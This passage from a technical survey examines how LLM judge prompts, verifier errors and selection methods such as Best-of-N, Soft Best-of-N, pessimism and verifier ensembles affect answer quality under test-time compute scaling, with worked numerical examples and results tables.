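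On AIME24, the controller scored 13.3% and the best fixed setting scored 10.0%. The contest has 30 problems, so the controller solved only one more, and the main results come from single runs. The best fixed setting differed between the two sets, which is a reason to want a controller. However, the researchers report that the PRM becomes less reliable on the hardest problems, so a controller that relies on PRM scores is weakest on the problems where a fixed budget is also most likely to fail.

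Controllers also use compute. According to Bae, a 2026 audit of video models found that no adaptive compute policy beat a uniform one once the compute used for verification was counted, though this was not claimed to hold everywhere.

No controller can make extra samples useful if the generator almost never produces a correct answer. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) therefore changes what the generator is likely to produce. On GPQA-Diamond, prompts built from similar questions consistently gave higher coverage than a fixed prompt with the same number of samples. The full method also resamples unsolved problems in rounds. But Bae notes that the method uses the true answers to decide which problems are solved, and a deployed system would need a reliable verifier instead.

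## How much depends on the wording of a verifier's prompt?

A prompted judge's instructions largely define what counts as a good answer. Two careful people will write those instructions differently, and the differences can change many verdicts. Their effect on the answer that Best-of-N returns is less certain, because few researchers have measured it.

### What a judge prompt fixes

Kalra and Tang (2025), in *VERDICT*, a software library for building judges, separate a judge's instructions from its model, its scale, and the format of its input and output. Someone who wants to use a judge for selection has to settle at least six things:

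- the criteria, such as a correct final answer or correct reasoning throughout
- the scale, which might be yes or no, 1 to 5, or 1 to 20
- whether the judge may abstain, and what the system does with an answer if it does
- which graded examples to include, if any
- the order of the candidates, if the judge sees more than one at a time
- how the judge's words become a score

The last choice can decide the winner by itself. Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 20. For the first answer, it assigns a probability of 60% to a score of 14 and 40% to a score of 10. For the second, it assigns 55% to 14 and 45% to 18. A system that takes the most probable score gives both answers 14, so they tie. A system that averages the scores, weighted by their probabilities, gives them 12.4 and 15.8, so the second answer wins.

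The order of the candidates matters because a judge may favour whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Kwok and colleagues therefore arrange the candidates in a random circle and compare neighbours. Each candidate then appears once in each position, so a general preference for one position cancels out on average.

Changing the acceptance criteria in a prompt can reverse the verdict even if the judge makes no mistake. An invented answer to the egg problem shows how: "She uses 3 + 4 = 8 eggs, which leaves 16 − 8 = 9, so she makes 9 × 2 = 18 dollars." The two arithmetic errors cancel, and the final answer is right. A perfect judge accepts this solution if the prompt requires only a correct final answer, and rejects it if the prompt requires every step to be correct. Both prompts are reasonable, but the rejection is a false one for a user who only wants the number, and the acceptance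 is a false one for a teacher who wants a solution to show students.

People also disagree about whether an answer meets a written requirement. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed ambiguous requirements, then had two groups of annotators label 2,458 cases under the same guidelines. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the cases.

### How often the verdicts change

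Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured how prompt wording affects judges that decide whether a citation is real or fabricated. They gave four models the same 150 citations, 81 fabricated and 69 real, under four prompts. The default prompt listed the kinds of error to look for. One variant dropped this list, another encouraged the judge to answer "uncertain" when in doubt, and a third compressed the instructions.

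Switching from the default prompt to another changed 17.4% of verdicts on average, or 13.6% excluding changes to or from "uncertain". GPT-5.1's verdicts changed most often, at 25.8%. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed, so most of these changes probably come from the wording rather than chance.

A single change of wording also lowered the false alarm rate by 10.6 to 36.8 percentage points for three of the four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest drop was 4.3 points.

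A false alarm here is a real citation that the judge flags as fabricated, which corresponds to rejecting a correct answer. As false alarms fell, the judge let more fabricated citations through, which corresponds to accepting a wrong answer. The table compares the default prompt with a wording that gave each model its lowest false alarm rate, and it excludes citations on which the judge answered "uncertain".

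| Judge | Prompt | Real citations accepted | Fabricated citations accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Default | 88% | 9% | 9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Uncertain" encouraged | 98% | 33% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Default | 42% | 9% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | Compressed | 79% | 28% | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Default | 10% | 3% | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | "Uncertain" encouraged | 40% | 13% | 3.1 |
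| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 87% | 53% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | "Uncertain" encouraged | 91% | 62% | 1.5 |

The last column gives the ratio t/f, which determines how far a user can trust an accepted answer. All four judges had their highest ratio under the default prompt, which also produced the most false alarms. If a judge of maths answers changed as Sonnet did, accepted answers to a problem with a pass rate of 20% would be correct about 42% of the time instead of 71%. Treating Sonnet's abstentions as rejections would help only a little, since Sonnet would still accept at least 28% of the fabricated citations. The counts are small. DeepSeek, for example, accepted only two fabricated citations under the default prompt, so its ratio of 4.0 could easily be far off.

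Rewording the prompt worked much like lowering a threshold, because the judges accepted more citations of both kinds, real and fabricated. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, the average of their accuracy on real citations and their accuracy on fabricated ones improved even though t/f fell. A developer who chose the prompt by that average would have made accepted citations less trustworthy.

The models' ranking by F1, a measure that combines missed fabrications and false alarms, stayed the same under all four prompts except for a near-tie between Sonnet and GPT-5.1. Kim and colleagues rely on this stability when they compare how models handle papers published before and after the models' training data ends. However, they varied the prompt only on a sample from the main benchmark, which consists mostly of older papers, so they did not test whether the ranking is equally stable on newer ones.

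Changing the criteria affected the ranking more than rewording them did. Some of the benchmark's errors are real works cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. When the researchers counted flags on these citations as mistakes by the judge, 16 of 20 tools changed rank and a different tool came first.

### Are weaker judges more sensitive?

Peng and colleagues compared three prompts for checking whether an AI agent's output meets a written requirement: a default, a flexible prompt that accepts equivalent wording, and a strict prompt that demands explicit and complete fulfilment. The table shows how the flexible and strict prompts changed judges' balanced accuracy on records of coding agents' work, in percentage points relative to the default. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on outputs that meet the requirement and its accuracy on outputs that do not. The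 strongest judge is listed first.

| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |

The weakest judge had the largest change between prompts, but the strongest had the second largest, which only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The strict prompt helped the three weakest judges and hurt the three strongest, so a prompt tuned on a weak judge could be a poor choice for a stronger one. On research reports, the largest change was 4.0 points, again for Kimi. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, or about 170 coding cases, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

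Results can also change when the prompt stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran two hosted Claude models in May 2026 and again in September, with the same model names, prompt, citations and settings. The false alarm rate of Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and that of Sonnet 4.6 from 12.7% to 16.1%. Someone who had tuned an acceptance rule in May would have been applying it to a verifier that behaved differently by September.

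### Random variation and shared bias

A judge that samples its response can give different verdicts on the same answer under the same prompt. Calling it several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this variation. But if the judge is usually wrong about an answer, a majority vote makes the mistake more likely. The table shows how often a majority accepts each of two wrong answers, one that the judge accepts in 30% of calls and one that it accepts in 70%.

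| Votes | Accepted in 30% of calls | Accepted in 70% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |

If a pool contains equal numbers of both kinds, the false acceptance rate is 50% no matter how many votes the system takes. Voting helps only if the judge is right more than half the time on most of the answers.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit from voting came from the first three to five votes, and further votes changed little. Voting helped more with coding records than with research reports.

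Averaging scores has a similar limit. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1, that the judge's consistent errors have a variance of 0.5, and that random variation between calls adds a variance of 1. If all three are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of the Best-of-N winner is proportional to the correlation between score and quality, which for K calls per answer is

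correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.5 + 1/K).

This is 0.63 for one call, 0.76 for four and 0.80 for sixteen, and it cannot exceed 0.82. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, the judge picked the better of two attempts 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. They attribute the diminishing returns to errors on harder examples that recur across evaluations.

Different models can share a bias too. Kim and colleagues had three models label 80 fabricated citations from real papers and 52 genuine ones that the benchmark had originally mislabelled as fabricated. The majority vote was right on 97.5% of the fabricated citations but only 32.7% of the genuine ones. The researchers chose those 52 citations because an earlier check had got them wrong, so the second figure exaggerates the problem, but it still shows that a vote can repeat an earlier mistake.

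Some shared biases make judges accept bad answers. Kalra and Tang warn that judges can favour superficial qualities unrelated to whether an answer is right. Repeated votes under the same prompt would keep rewarding those qualities.

### Finer scores and separate criteria

Kwok and colleagues tried to get more information from each judgement by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which compared successful and failed attempts at the same Terminal-Bench task. Its share of correct comparisons rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when they replaced the coarsest scoring scale with one of 20 levels and averaged the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

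In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output, and only one of two attempts succeeded. An ordinary judge with a scale of 1 to 5 compared the attempts 100 times. It rated the successful one higher 12 times and tied them 88 times, so breaking ties at random would have picked the successful attempt about 56 times. Averaging over the same five levels picked it 69 times, and averaging over 20 levels picked it 77 times. But the 20-level version rated the failed attempt higher 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did. The coarser scale might therefore suit a system that can ask a person to settle ties.

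Splitting the criteria also helped. The researchers asked separately whether an attempt met all the requirements, whether its output had the expected form, and whether its logs were free of signs of failure, instead of asking only whether it was correct. With any one criterion, 75.2% to 76.4% of comparisons were correct, and averaging the three raised this to 78.3%. Using a separate call for each criterion may be important, because when Peng and colleagues put four or five requirements about a coding record into one call, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. Combining requirements made little difference on research reports.

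With all these changes together, and a tournament of paired comparisons, Kwok and colleagues' method improved the selected attempts on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average single attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench | 5 | 70.2% | 73.3% | not given |

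The method captured 38% of the possible gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench Verified. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so the improvement there was about three tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, the three attempts came from different models, and the selected attempts beat the best of those models by only 1.4 points. These results reflect several techniques combined, so they don't measure how much each part of the prompt contributed. They are also weak evidence about selection from large pools, because the method had at most five attempts to choose from.

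### Letting a program write the prompt

A developer with labelled examples can have a program search for a better prompt. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, did this with 250 labelled answers per dataset. The program could rewrite the instructions and, in some runs, add three or five worked examples. They then tested the judges on questions held out of the search.

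The best judge's precision was 3.8% higher on average than with a prompt that simply told it to reason step by step. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, so it matters for selection, and it rose largely because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The largest gain was 9%, on MATH500, where adding worked examples also helped. On the other datasets, letting the program change more had no clear effect. More labelled data raised precision slightly on most datasets but hardly at all on one. The researchers used handwritten prompts in their main experiments and did not report whether the optimised prompts helped select better answers.

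Kim and colleagues optimised the citation prompt for a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Balanced accuracy rose by 10 points on the 200 citations used for tuning but by only 5.9 points on 831 new ones, so part of the improvement did not carry over.

The optimised prompt would also be a doubtful choice for selection. On the new citations, it raised the share of real citations accepted from 53% to 78% and the share of fabricated ones accepted from 13% to 25%, so the ratio t/f fell from 4.1 to 3.1. The prompt did improve on the program's objective, which penalised both errors equally. For selection on hard problems, where most candidates are wrong, the objective should penalise false acceptances more heavily. A better model helped more than a better prompt. With the default prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted 80% of the real citations and 10% of the fabricated ones.

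### Does the wording change the selected answer?

Most of this evidence concerns verdicts, and a changed verdict does not always change the answer that Best-of-N selects. If a new wording lowers every answer's score by the same amount, Best-of-N returns the same answer, although a system with a fixed acceptance threshold would reject more answers. A wording that changes the scores of only a few top-ranked answers would change few verdicts, but it could change which answer is selected when N is large.

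Random errors in verdicts can greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions. Selection reached 77.2% accuracy with a perfect verifier, 53.1% when the researchers reversed 10% of the verdicts, and 28.7% when they reversed 30%. A verifier that measured a property only weakly related to correctness reached about 21%, no better than picking at random.

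When two prompts give opposite verdicts on a citation, exactly one of them is wrong. In *HALLMARK*, 13.6% of definite verdicts changed with the prompt, so the two prompts' average error rate is at least 6.8%. This figure does not show which prompt is better. Most of the changes were towards acceptance, which would not be expected from random reversals.

A few experiments measure selection directly. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared scoring each answer once with averaging the same verifier's scores from five different prompts. Llama 3.3 70B generated the answers, and the table gives the accuracy of the selected ones.

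| Selection method | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample, no selection | 78.0% | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Best judge, one prompt | 90.2% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Best judge, five prompts | 88.1% | 57.2% | 80.8% |
| Best reward model, one prompt | 94.4% | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| Best reward model, five prompts | 93.2% | 55.3% | 82.5% |

In these figures, the extra prompts lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points for the judge and 1.2 for the reward model, although the paper describes small average gains. Both lost accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. If the researchers picked the best verifiers by their results with one prompt, the comparison favours that prompt. Either way, the gain from selection was far larger than the difference between using one prompt and five. The averages don't show how the five prompts differed, so one could still have been much worse than the rest.

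Kwok and colleagues compared showing the judge one candidate at a time with showing it two. On problems from the HMMT maths contest, Best-of-N reached 63.5% with single candidates and 73.3% with an earlier pairwise method. On AIME the figures were 83.3% and 86.0%, and on SWE-Bench Lite they were 29.7% and 31.0%. The pairwise method used three times as many judge calls, so its advantage may come partly from the extra computation.

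Smaller changes of form seem to matter less. *Score × Decoder* (2026) tested prompts in which a model checks its own answers, varying only the meaningless filler text, such as a row of dots or a countdown. The choice of filler made no meaningful difference to Best-of-N for a chat model, but a countdown modestly improved it for a base model, which has no training in following instructions. In votes among answers, all the variants came within 0.8 percentage points of one another. These prompts all asked for the same judgement, so the result does not carry over to prompts with different criteria or strictness. None of these experiments measures accuracy as N grows under several wordings of the criteria, which would be needed to see whether a prompt moves the hacking threshold.

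## Which remedies work, and what do they need?

The simplest remedy for inference-time reward hacking is to lower N, but that requires knowing the N at which answer quality starts to decline. Other remedies keep a large pool of answers and change how the system chooses from it, or they change the verifier. Nearly all of them require choosing a setting, and a setting tuned on one workload may be wrong for the next.

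### Choosing less greedily

Best-of-N always returns the top-scoring answer. Soft Best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues recommend as a hedge against a faulty verifier, draws one answer from the pool at random, with

probability of an answer = exp(λ × its score) ÷ (the sum of exp(λ × score) over the pool).

At λ = 0, every answer in the pool is equally likely. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary Best-of-N.

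Take three solutions to the egg problem, and suppose the verifier overrates the one that forgets the muffins:

| Answer | Score | Chance at λ = 2 | Chance at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (correct) | 0.80 | 36% | 27% |
| 26 (wrong) | 0.85 | 40% | 73% |
| 18 (correct) | 0.60 | 24% | 0.5% |

Best-of-N would return the wrong answer, 26, every time. Soft Best-of-N returns the correct answer 60% of the time at λ = 2 and 27% of the time at λ = 20. If the verifier had scored the wrong solution 0.55, λ = 20 would be the better choice, because it would return a wrong answer less than 1% of the time, compared with 27% at λ = 2. The right λ depends on how far the user can trust the verifier's top-ranked solutions.

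Soft selection limits the damage from a large pool, but Best-of-N with a small pool can still do better. In the example where the top 5% of the ranking is worthless, Best-of-N gets an average true reward of 0.62 with four samples and 0.04 with 64. Soft Best-of-N, applied to percentiles instead of raw scores, peaks at 0.59 with a very large pool, when λ is about 4.5.

Best-of-Poisson randomises the number of samples instead. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs Best-of-N with that many samples. The user can smoothly adjust a single setting, μ. Khalaf and colleagues prove that the method achieves nearly the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, which measures distance from the generator's usual answers. For the same average proxy reward, its KL divergence exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007.

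That guarantee applies to the proxy, so it doesn't protect against errors in the proxy. With the same flawed top 5%, Best-of-Poisson's true reward peaks at 0.60, using about 4.5 samples on average, and falls to 0.04 at an average of 64. Its true reward also rose and then fell in the researchers' own experiments.

Tuned Soft Best-of-N did better than Best-of-N at large N. In the experiment with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, where the proxy was wrong about the top 5%, its true reward was about 10% higher from N = 50 onwards. With trained proxies, it kept true reward from falling after its peak. For proxies that lowered true reward from the first extra sample, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the proxy.

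### Finding the turning point from labelled answers

HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to choose N, λ or μ. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles, calculates how fast the average true reward changes as the setting increases, and finds the setting where that rate is zero. For N, it rounds the result to a whole number.

For the flawed top 5%, the slope is zero when

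1 ÷ (N × (N + 1)) = −ln 0.95,

which gives N = 3.94, so HedgeTune would choose four samples. For Soft Best-of-N, the slope is zero when true reward and percentile have zero covariance among the answers the system would return. Until then, the higher-ranked of those answers still tend to be better, and a larger λ helps.

The calculation takes little compute, but the true scores it needs are harder to get. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a prompted judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Any errors in those scores carry over into the tuned setting. The scored answers also have to include enough from the top of the ranking. At N = 100, the winner usually comes from the top 1%, and a set of 1,000 scored answers contains only about ten of those.

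A slope of zero can also mark a low point, or the first of several peaks, because the theorem guaranteeing a single turning point is too strong as stated. Comparing the chosen setting with a few others on the same labelled answers would reveal most such mistakes. That comparison would also do much of what HedgeTune does, and the researchers say an ordinary search over settings can find a good value too.

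### Limiting how much selection can favour an answer

InferenceTimePessimism, the method of Huang and colleagues, gives each answer a weight:

weight = (score − cutoff) ÷ β, or zero if the score is below the cutoff.

The method sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. An answer with a weight of 3 should then be returned three times as often as the generator writes it. The system uses a form of rejection sampling. It goes through the samples in order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The resulting distribution maximises the average score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance from the generator's usual answers that penalises large increases in an answer's frequency especially heavily.

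The table shows how β affects the choice among four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A small β gives the same result as Best-of-N, and a large β spreads the choice across all four answers.

| β | Cutoff | Chance of 0.2 | Chance of 0.4 | Chance of 0.6 | Chance of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0% | 8% | 33% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

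When scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1/β + 1. If 0.1% of a generator's answers have a flaw that earns a perfect score, best-of-N returns a flawed answer 63% of the time at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 8,192. With β = 0.1, no answer can be returned more than 11 times as often as the generator produces it, so the user gets a flawed one at most about 1.1% of the time, regardless of pool size.

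For the same reason, the method's worst-case guarantee does not weaken as N grows. Leaving out constants, and once the pool has roughly 1/β samples or somewhat more,

regret ≤ √(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β,

where ε² is again the verifier's mean squared error and C measures how rarely the generator writes good answers. N does not appear. Accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it cannot fall below it.

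The best β is ε/√C, which makes the three terms equal. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, this β is about 0.0022, and each term is about 0.045. A β ten times too large or too small raises one of the terms to about 0.45. The method separates the protection against errors from the computing budget, but someone still has to choose β without knowing C or ε.

On GSM8K, the method improved accuracy with a weak verifier and reduced it somewhat with a strong one. Both results are expressed as relative changes from single-sample accuracy, with 8,192 samples per problem.

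| Generator | OASST, Best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ARMO-RM, Best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

These results use the best β for the new method but a fixed N for Best-of-N, which favours the new method. Huang and colleagues report that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about equally well. They expected this, because Best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. They suggest their method could have a larger advantage on finer measures, such as whether a whole proof is correct, but left that test to later work.

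### Distrusting unusual answers

The chi-squared penalty limits every answer's weight by the same rule. Caution, a method from *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), instead lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar.

Caution trains a second, small network to predict the reward model's internal features, the long list of numbers the reward model computes from each answer before scoring it. The small network is trained on the generator's ordinary answers to a set of questions, so it predicts the features of familiar answers well but those of unusual answers badly. When the system later chooses among N answers, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error from each score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training requires questions and sampled answers, but no correctness labels. At answer time, the method adds compute of the same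 order as scoring the answers.

The researchers trained the predictor on GSM8K questions and then tested it on three datasets, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as generator and OASST as reward model. The third dataset, BIG-Bench Hard, is mostly not about maths. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
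| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution added 9.6 points at N = 512 and 3.3 points at the peak. The paper describes accuracy with caution as rising steadily with N, but in these figures it falls by 1.5 points after the peak.

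Most of the gain came from the penalty. Choosing the most typical answer, without the reward model's score, came within a point of the full method on GSM8K at N = 512. On the other two sets it did better. Majority voting also favours typical answers and needs no reward model, but the main comparisons don't include it.

Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In one example, the solution that the reward model ranked first among 1,000 was long, wrong, and not in the requested answer format. Caution moved it to 996th place. On a different question, caution moved a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first. Accuracies of 8% to 14% on MATH-500 are low for this generator, so the grading may have marked correct answers in other formats as wrong.

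Two further tests show that the penalty depends on which features the small network predicts and how well it predicts them. When it had to predict the features of a random network instead of those of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor reproduced the features more accurately but did slightly worse than a small one, probably because it could predict unusual answers too. The method works only if the predictor is accurate on ordinary answers and inaccurate on unusual ones. It also cannot distinguish an unusual mistake from an unusually clever solution.

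### Sampling steps instead of ranking them

Beam search discards every partial solution below the top few, so one overrated step can crowd out the rest. Fadeeva and colleagues replace the ranking with a random acceptance rule. The generator proposes one next step, and the system accepts it with probability

(PRM score × OVM score)^α.

A step therefore has to look both correct and promising. If the system rejects it, the generator proposes another, up to five times. After five rejections, the system picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher acceptance probabilities. The system runs this procedure five times independently and takes a majority vote over the five final answers.

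The exponent α controls how strongly the scores affect which steps the system accepts. At α = 1, the system is 1.25 times as likely to accept a step with a combined score of 0.90 as one with a score of 0.72. At α = 10, it is more than nine times as likely, but it accepts even the higher-scoring step only 35% of the time.

The rule averaged 63.1% accuracy over the five sets of maths, science, common-sense and logic problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator and α = 10. The best competing method in the main comparison, OVM-guided beam search with a final vote, reached 60.7%. The advantage came partly from combining the two scores and partly from the random choice, and an ablation separates the two effects. Both columns give average accuracy with five solutions and up to five candidates per step.

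| Scores used | Beam search with a vote | Acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| OVM only | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| Both | 60.8% | 63.1% |

The rule gains most when it uses only the PRM, the verifier that misled beam search on subjects outside maths. It also keeps more variety among its solutions. On 100 OlympiadBench problems, at least one of five solutions was correct 52% of the time with α = 5, compared with 43% for PRM-guided beam search.

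The method needs an OVM trained for the generator, and that training required sampling ten continuations from each partial solution in the training data. It also uses about a third more computation than the best competing method. Its margin over simpler methods may be smaller than 2.4 points, because weighted voting among 25 solutions rose from 59.4% to 61.1% when the researchers scored each solution by its worst step instead of the product of its step scores.

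The theorem shows that the rule samples from exactly the intended distribution as long as it accepts one of the five proposals. But at α = 10, the rule rejected all five in 67% of steps and used the approximate fallback instead. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence for the rule than the theorem is.

### When does a verifier beat a plain vote?

Weighted voting with a discriminative verifier, which scores an answer directly without first writing a critique, is simpler. On the same five sets, a single answer was correct 47.9% of the time, a majority vote among 25 answers reached 56.2%, and a vote weighted by the PRM's scores reached 59.4%. Used this way, the PRM helped even in the subjects where it had misled beam search.

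Verification uses computation that could instead generate more samples. In Fadeeva and colleagues' estimates, the PRM is nearly five times the size of the generator, and using it to weight a vote among 25 answers takes almost six times as much computation as a plain vote. A plain vote among 25 answers used slightly less computation than a PRM-weighted vote among five and was more accurate, by 56.2% to 54.5%. The comparisons do not include a plain vote among about 140 answers, which would use as much computation as the weighted vote among 25. Plain voting gained only 3.2 points when the pool grew from 5 to 25 answers, so even with 140 it might not have matched the weighted vote's accuracy.

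A smaller verifier would reduce the computation spent on checking answers relative to writing them. In *Weaver*, a method for combining many verifiers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the full method's accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%. If computation is proportional to model size, replacing the PRM in Fadeeva and colleagues' experiment with a verifier that small would mean that checking 25 answers took about a quarter as much computation as writing them. However, the small verifier might not choose answers as well in that experiment.

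### Combining weak verifiers

Weaver starts from the observation that verifiers differ greatly in quality. Across its 33 reward models and judges, the accuracy of the answers each one selected varied by as much as 37.5 points on some tasks. A plain average gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best. Weights found using correct labels for every answer beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but weights learned in the ordinary way from labels for only 1% of the data lost about 20% of their accuracy.

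Weaver estimates the weights mostly from agreement. It converts each verifier's scores to accept or reject, discards verifiers that seem poor, and looks at how often the rest agree. Suppose half the answers are correct, and two verifiers each accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same answer

0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 34%

of the time. Two verifiers that accepted half the answers at random would both accept only 25%. The extra nine points reveal how accurate the verifiers are, without anyone marking the answers. Weaver needs labels only to estimate what share of answers is correct, and uses about 1% of the data for this, often just five to ten questions.

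Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and maths tasks with Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and verifiers of about the same size or smaller. This was 13.5% better than majority voting and close to the 86.7% scored by o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. The full method takes a lot of compute because dozens of models have to score every answer.

Weaver's main weakness is its assumption that verifiers make mistakes independently. At a pass rate of 5%, if three independent verifiers of the kind above all accept an answer, it is correct 77% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the figure is 17%, the same as for a single verifier, but Weaver would treat their near-perfect agreement as a sign of accuracy. Judges share mistakes, as Iyengar found on MATH-500. Weaver's results suggest that a varied collection of verifiers can still be useful, but adding more of the same kind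 may increase confidence more than accuracy.

### Checking one requirement at a time

A single score can hide a failure on one requirement when an answer does well on the others. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) check each requirement separately and accept an answer only if it passes every check. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Passing it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 4.75. Two independent checks like this accept about 90% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones, which raises the factor to about 23. If both checks miss the same errors, the second adds little.

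Each check has a known cost and a manually set threshold. Because a check's results can vary, the system repeats it and certifies an answer only when there is enough confidence that the answer's average result on every check is above that check's threshold. An algorithm chooses which answer to check next and which check to run, favouring answers that seem cheap to certify. On synthetic data, the algorithm certified more good answers with the same budget than splitting it evenly or ignoring costs did.

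The test on real answers used 100 GSM8K questions with one solution each from Qwen3-8B. The check that took the least compute was whether the solution contained a readable final answer. The second check compared the solution's answer with one new attempt by the same model, and the third compared it with the majority answer from five new attempts. The new algorithm again certified the most correct answers.

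These checks measure whether the model is consistent with itself. If it left out the muffins in 60% of its attempts at the egg problem, the wrong answer, 26, would pass the second check 60% of the time and the third 68%. Both rates are above the 50% threshold, so enough repetition would certify 26. The statistical guarantee only limits mistakes about the checks' averages, so a certified answer can still be wrong, as Xue and colleagues point out.

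Certification can also require many repetitions. With 100 questions, three checks and a 5% limit on the chance of any false certificate, the formula requires 163 repetitions of a check that passes every time. Repeating the second and third checks that often takes nearly 1,000 new solutions to certify one answer. The formula allows for noisier scores than yes-or-no checks produce, so a tighter one would need roughly a quarter as many repetitions. The experiment reused stored results instead of generating new solutions.

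### Tasks that are easy to check

The most complete remedy is a verifier that does not accept wrong answers. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication. With such a verifier, sampling more answers can only help, even when correct ones are rare. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that with a perfect verifier, Llama 3.1 8B can match Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on MATH500 and on MiniF2F, a set of formal maths problems.

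Many tasks have no such check. If the answer to a word problem is that Janet makes 18 dollars, the only obvious way to check it is to solve the problem again. Lean can check a formal proof, but not every mathematical argument is written in a form it can process. Someone also has to translate the question into Lean correctly, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Changing the question sometimes makes checking easier. It is hard to confirm that a delivery route is the shortest possible, but easy to confirm that it visits every address and is under 100 kilometres. If any route that meets those two conditions is good enough, a system can safely sample as many routes as it likes. But if the user also cares about left turns or school traffic and the check omits them, the system can still select a bad route that passes.

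### Do the settings carry over?

A remedy is most useful if its own setting keeps working when the generator, the verifier or the subject changes. The tests of this are uneven:

| Remedy | What it needs | Setting left to choose | Evidence on a new model or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson, with HedgeTune | Answers with true scores | λ or μ | Not tested in the main experiments, which tuned each proxy separately |
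| InferenceTimePessimism | A scored verifier | β | Several models and subjects, but the main tables use the best β |
| Caution | Ordinary answers, unmarked | Weight of the penalty | New subjects, with the same generator and verifier |
| Acceptance rule | A PRM and an OVM | α | Same values of α across five sets of problems |
| Weighted voting | A scored verifier | How to combine step scores | Usually gains, sometimes small losses |
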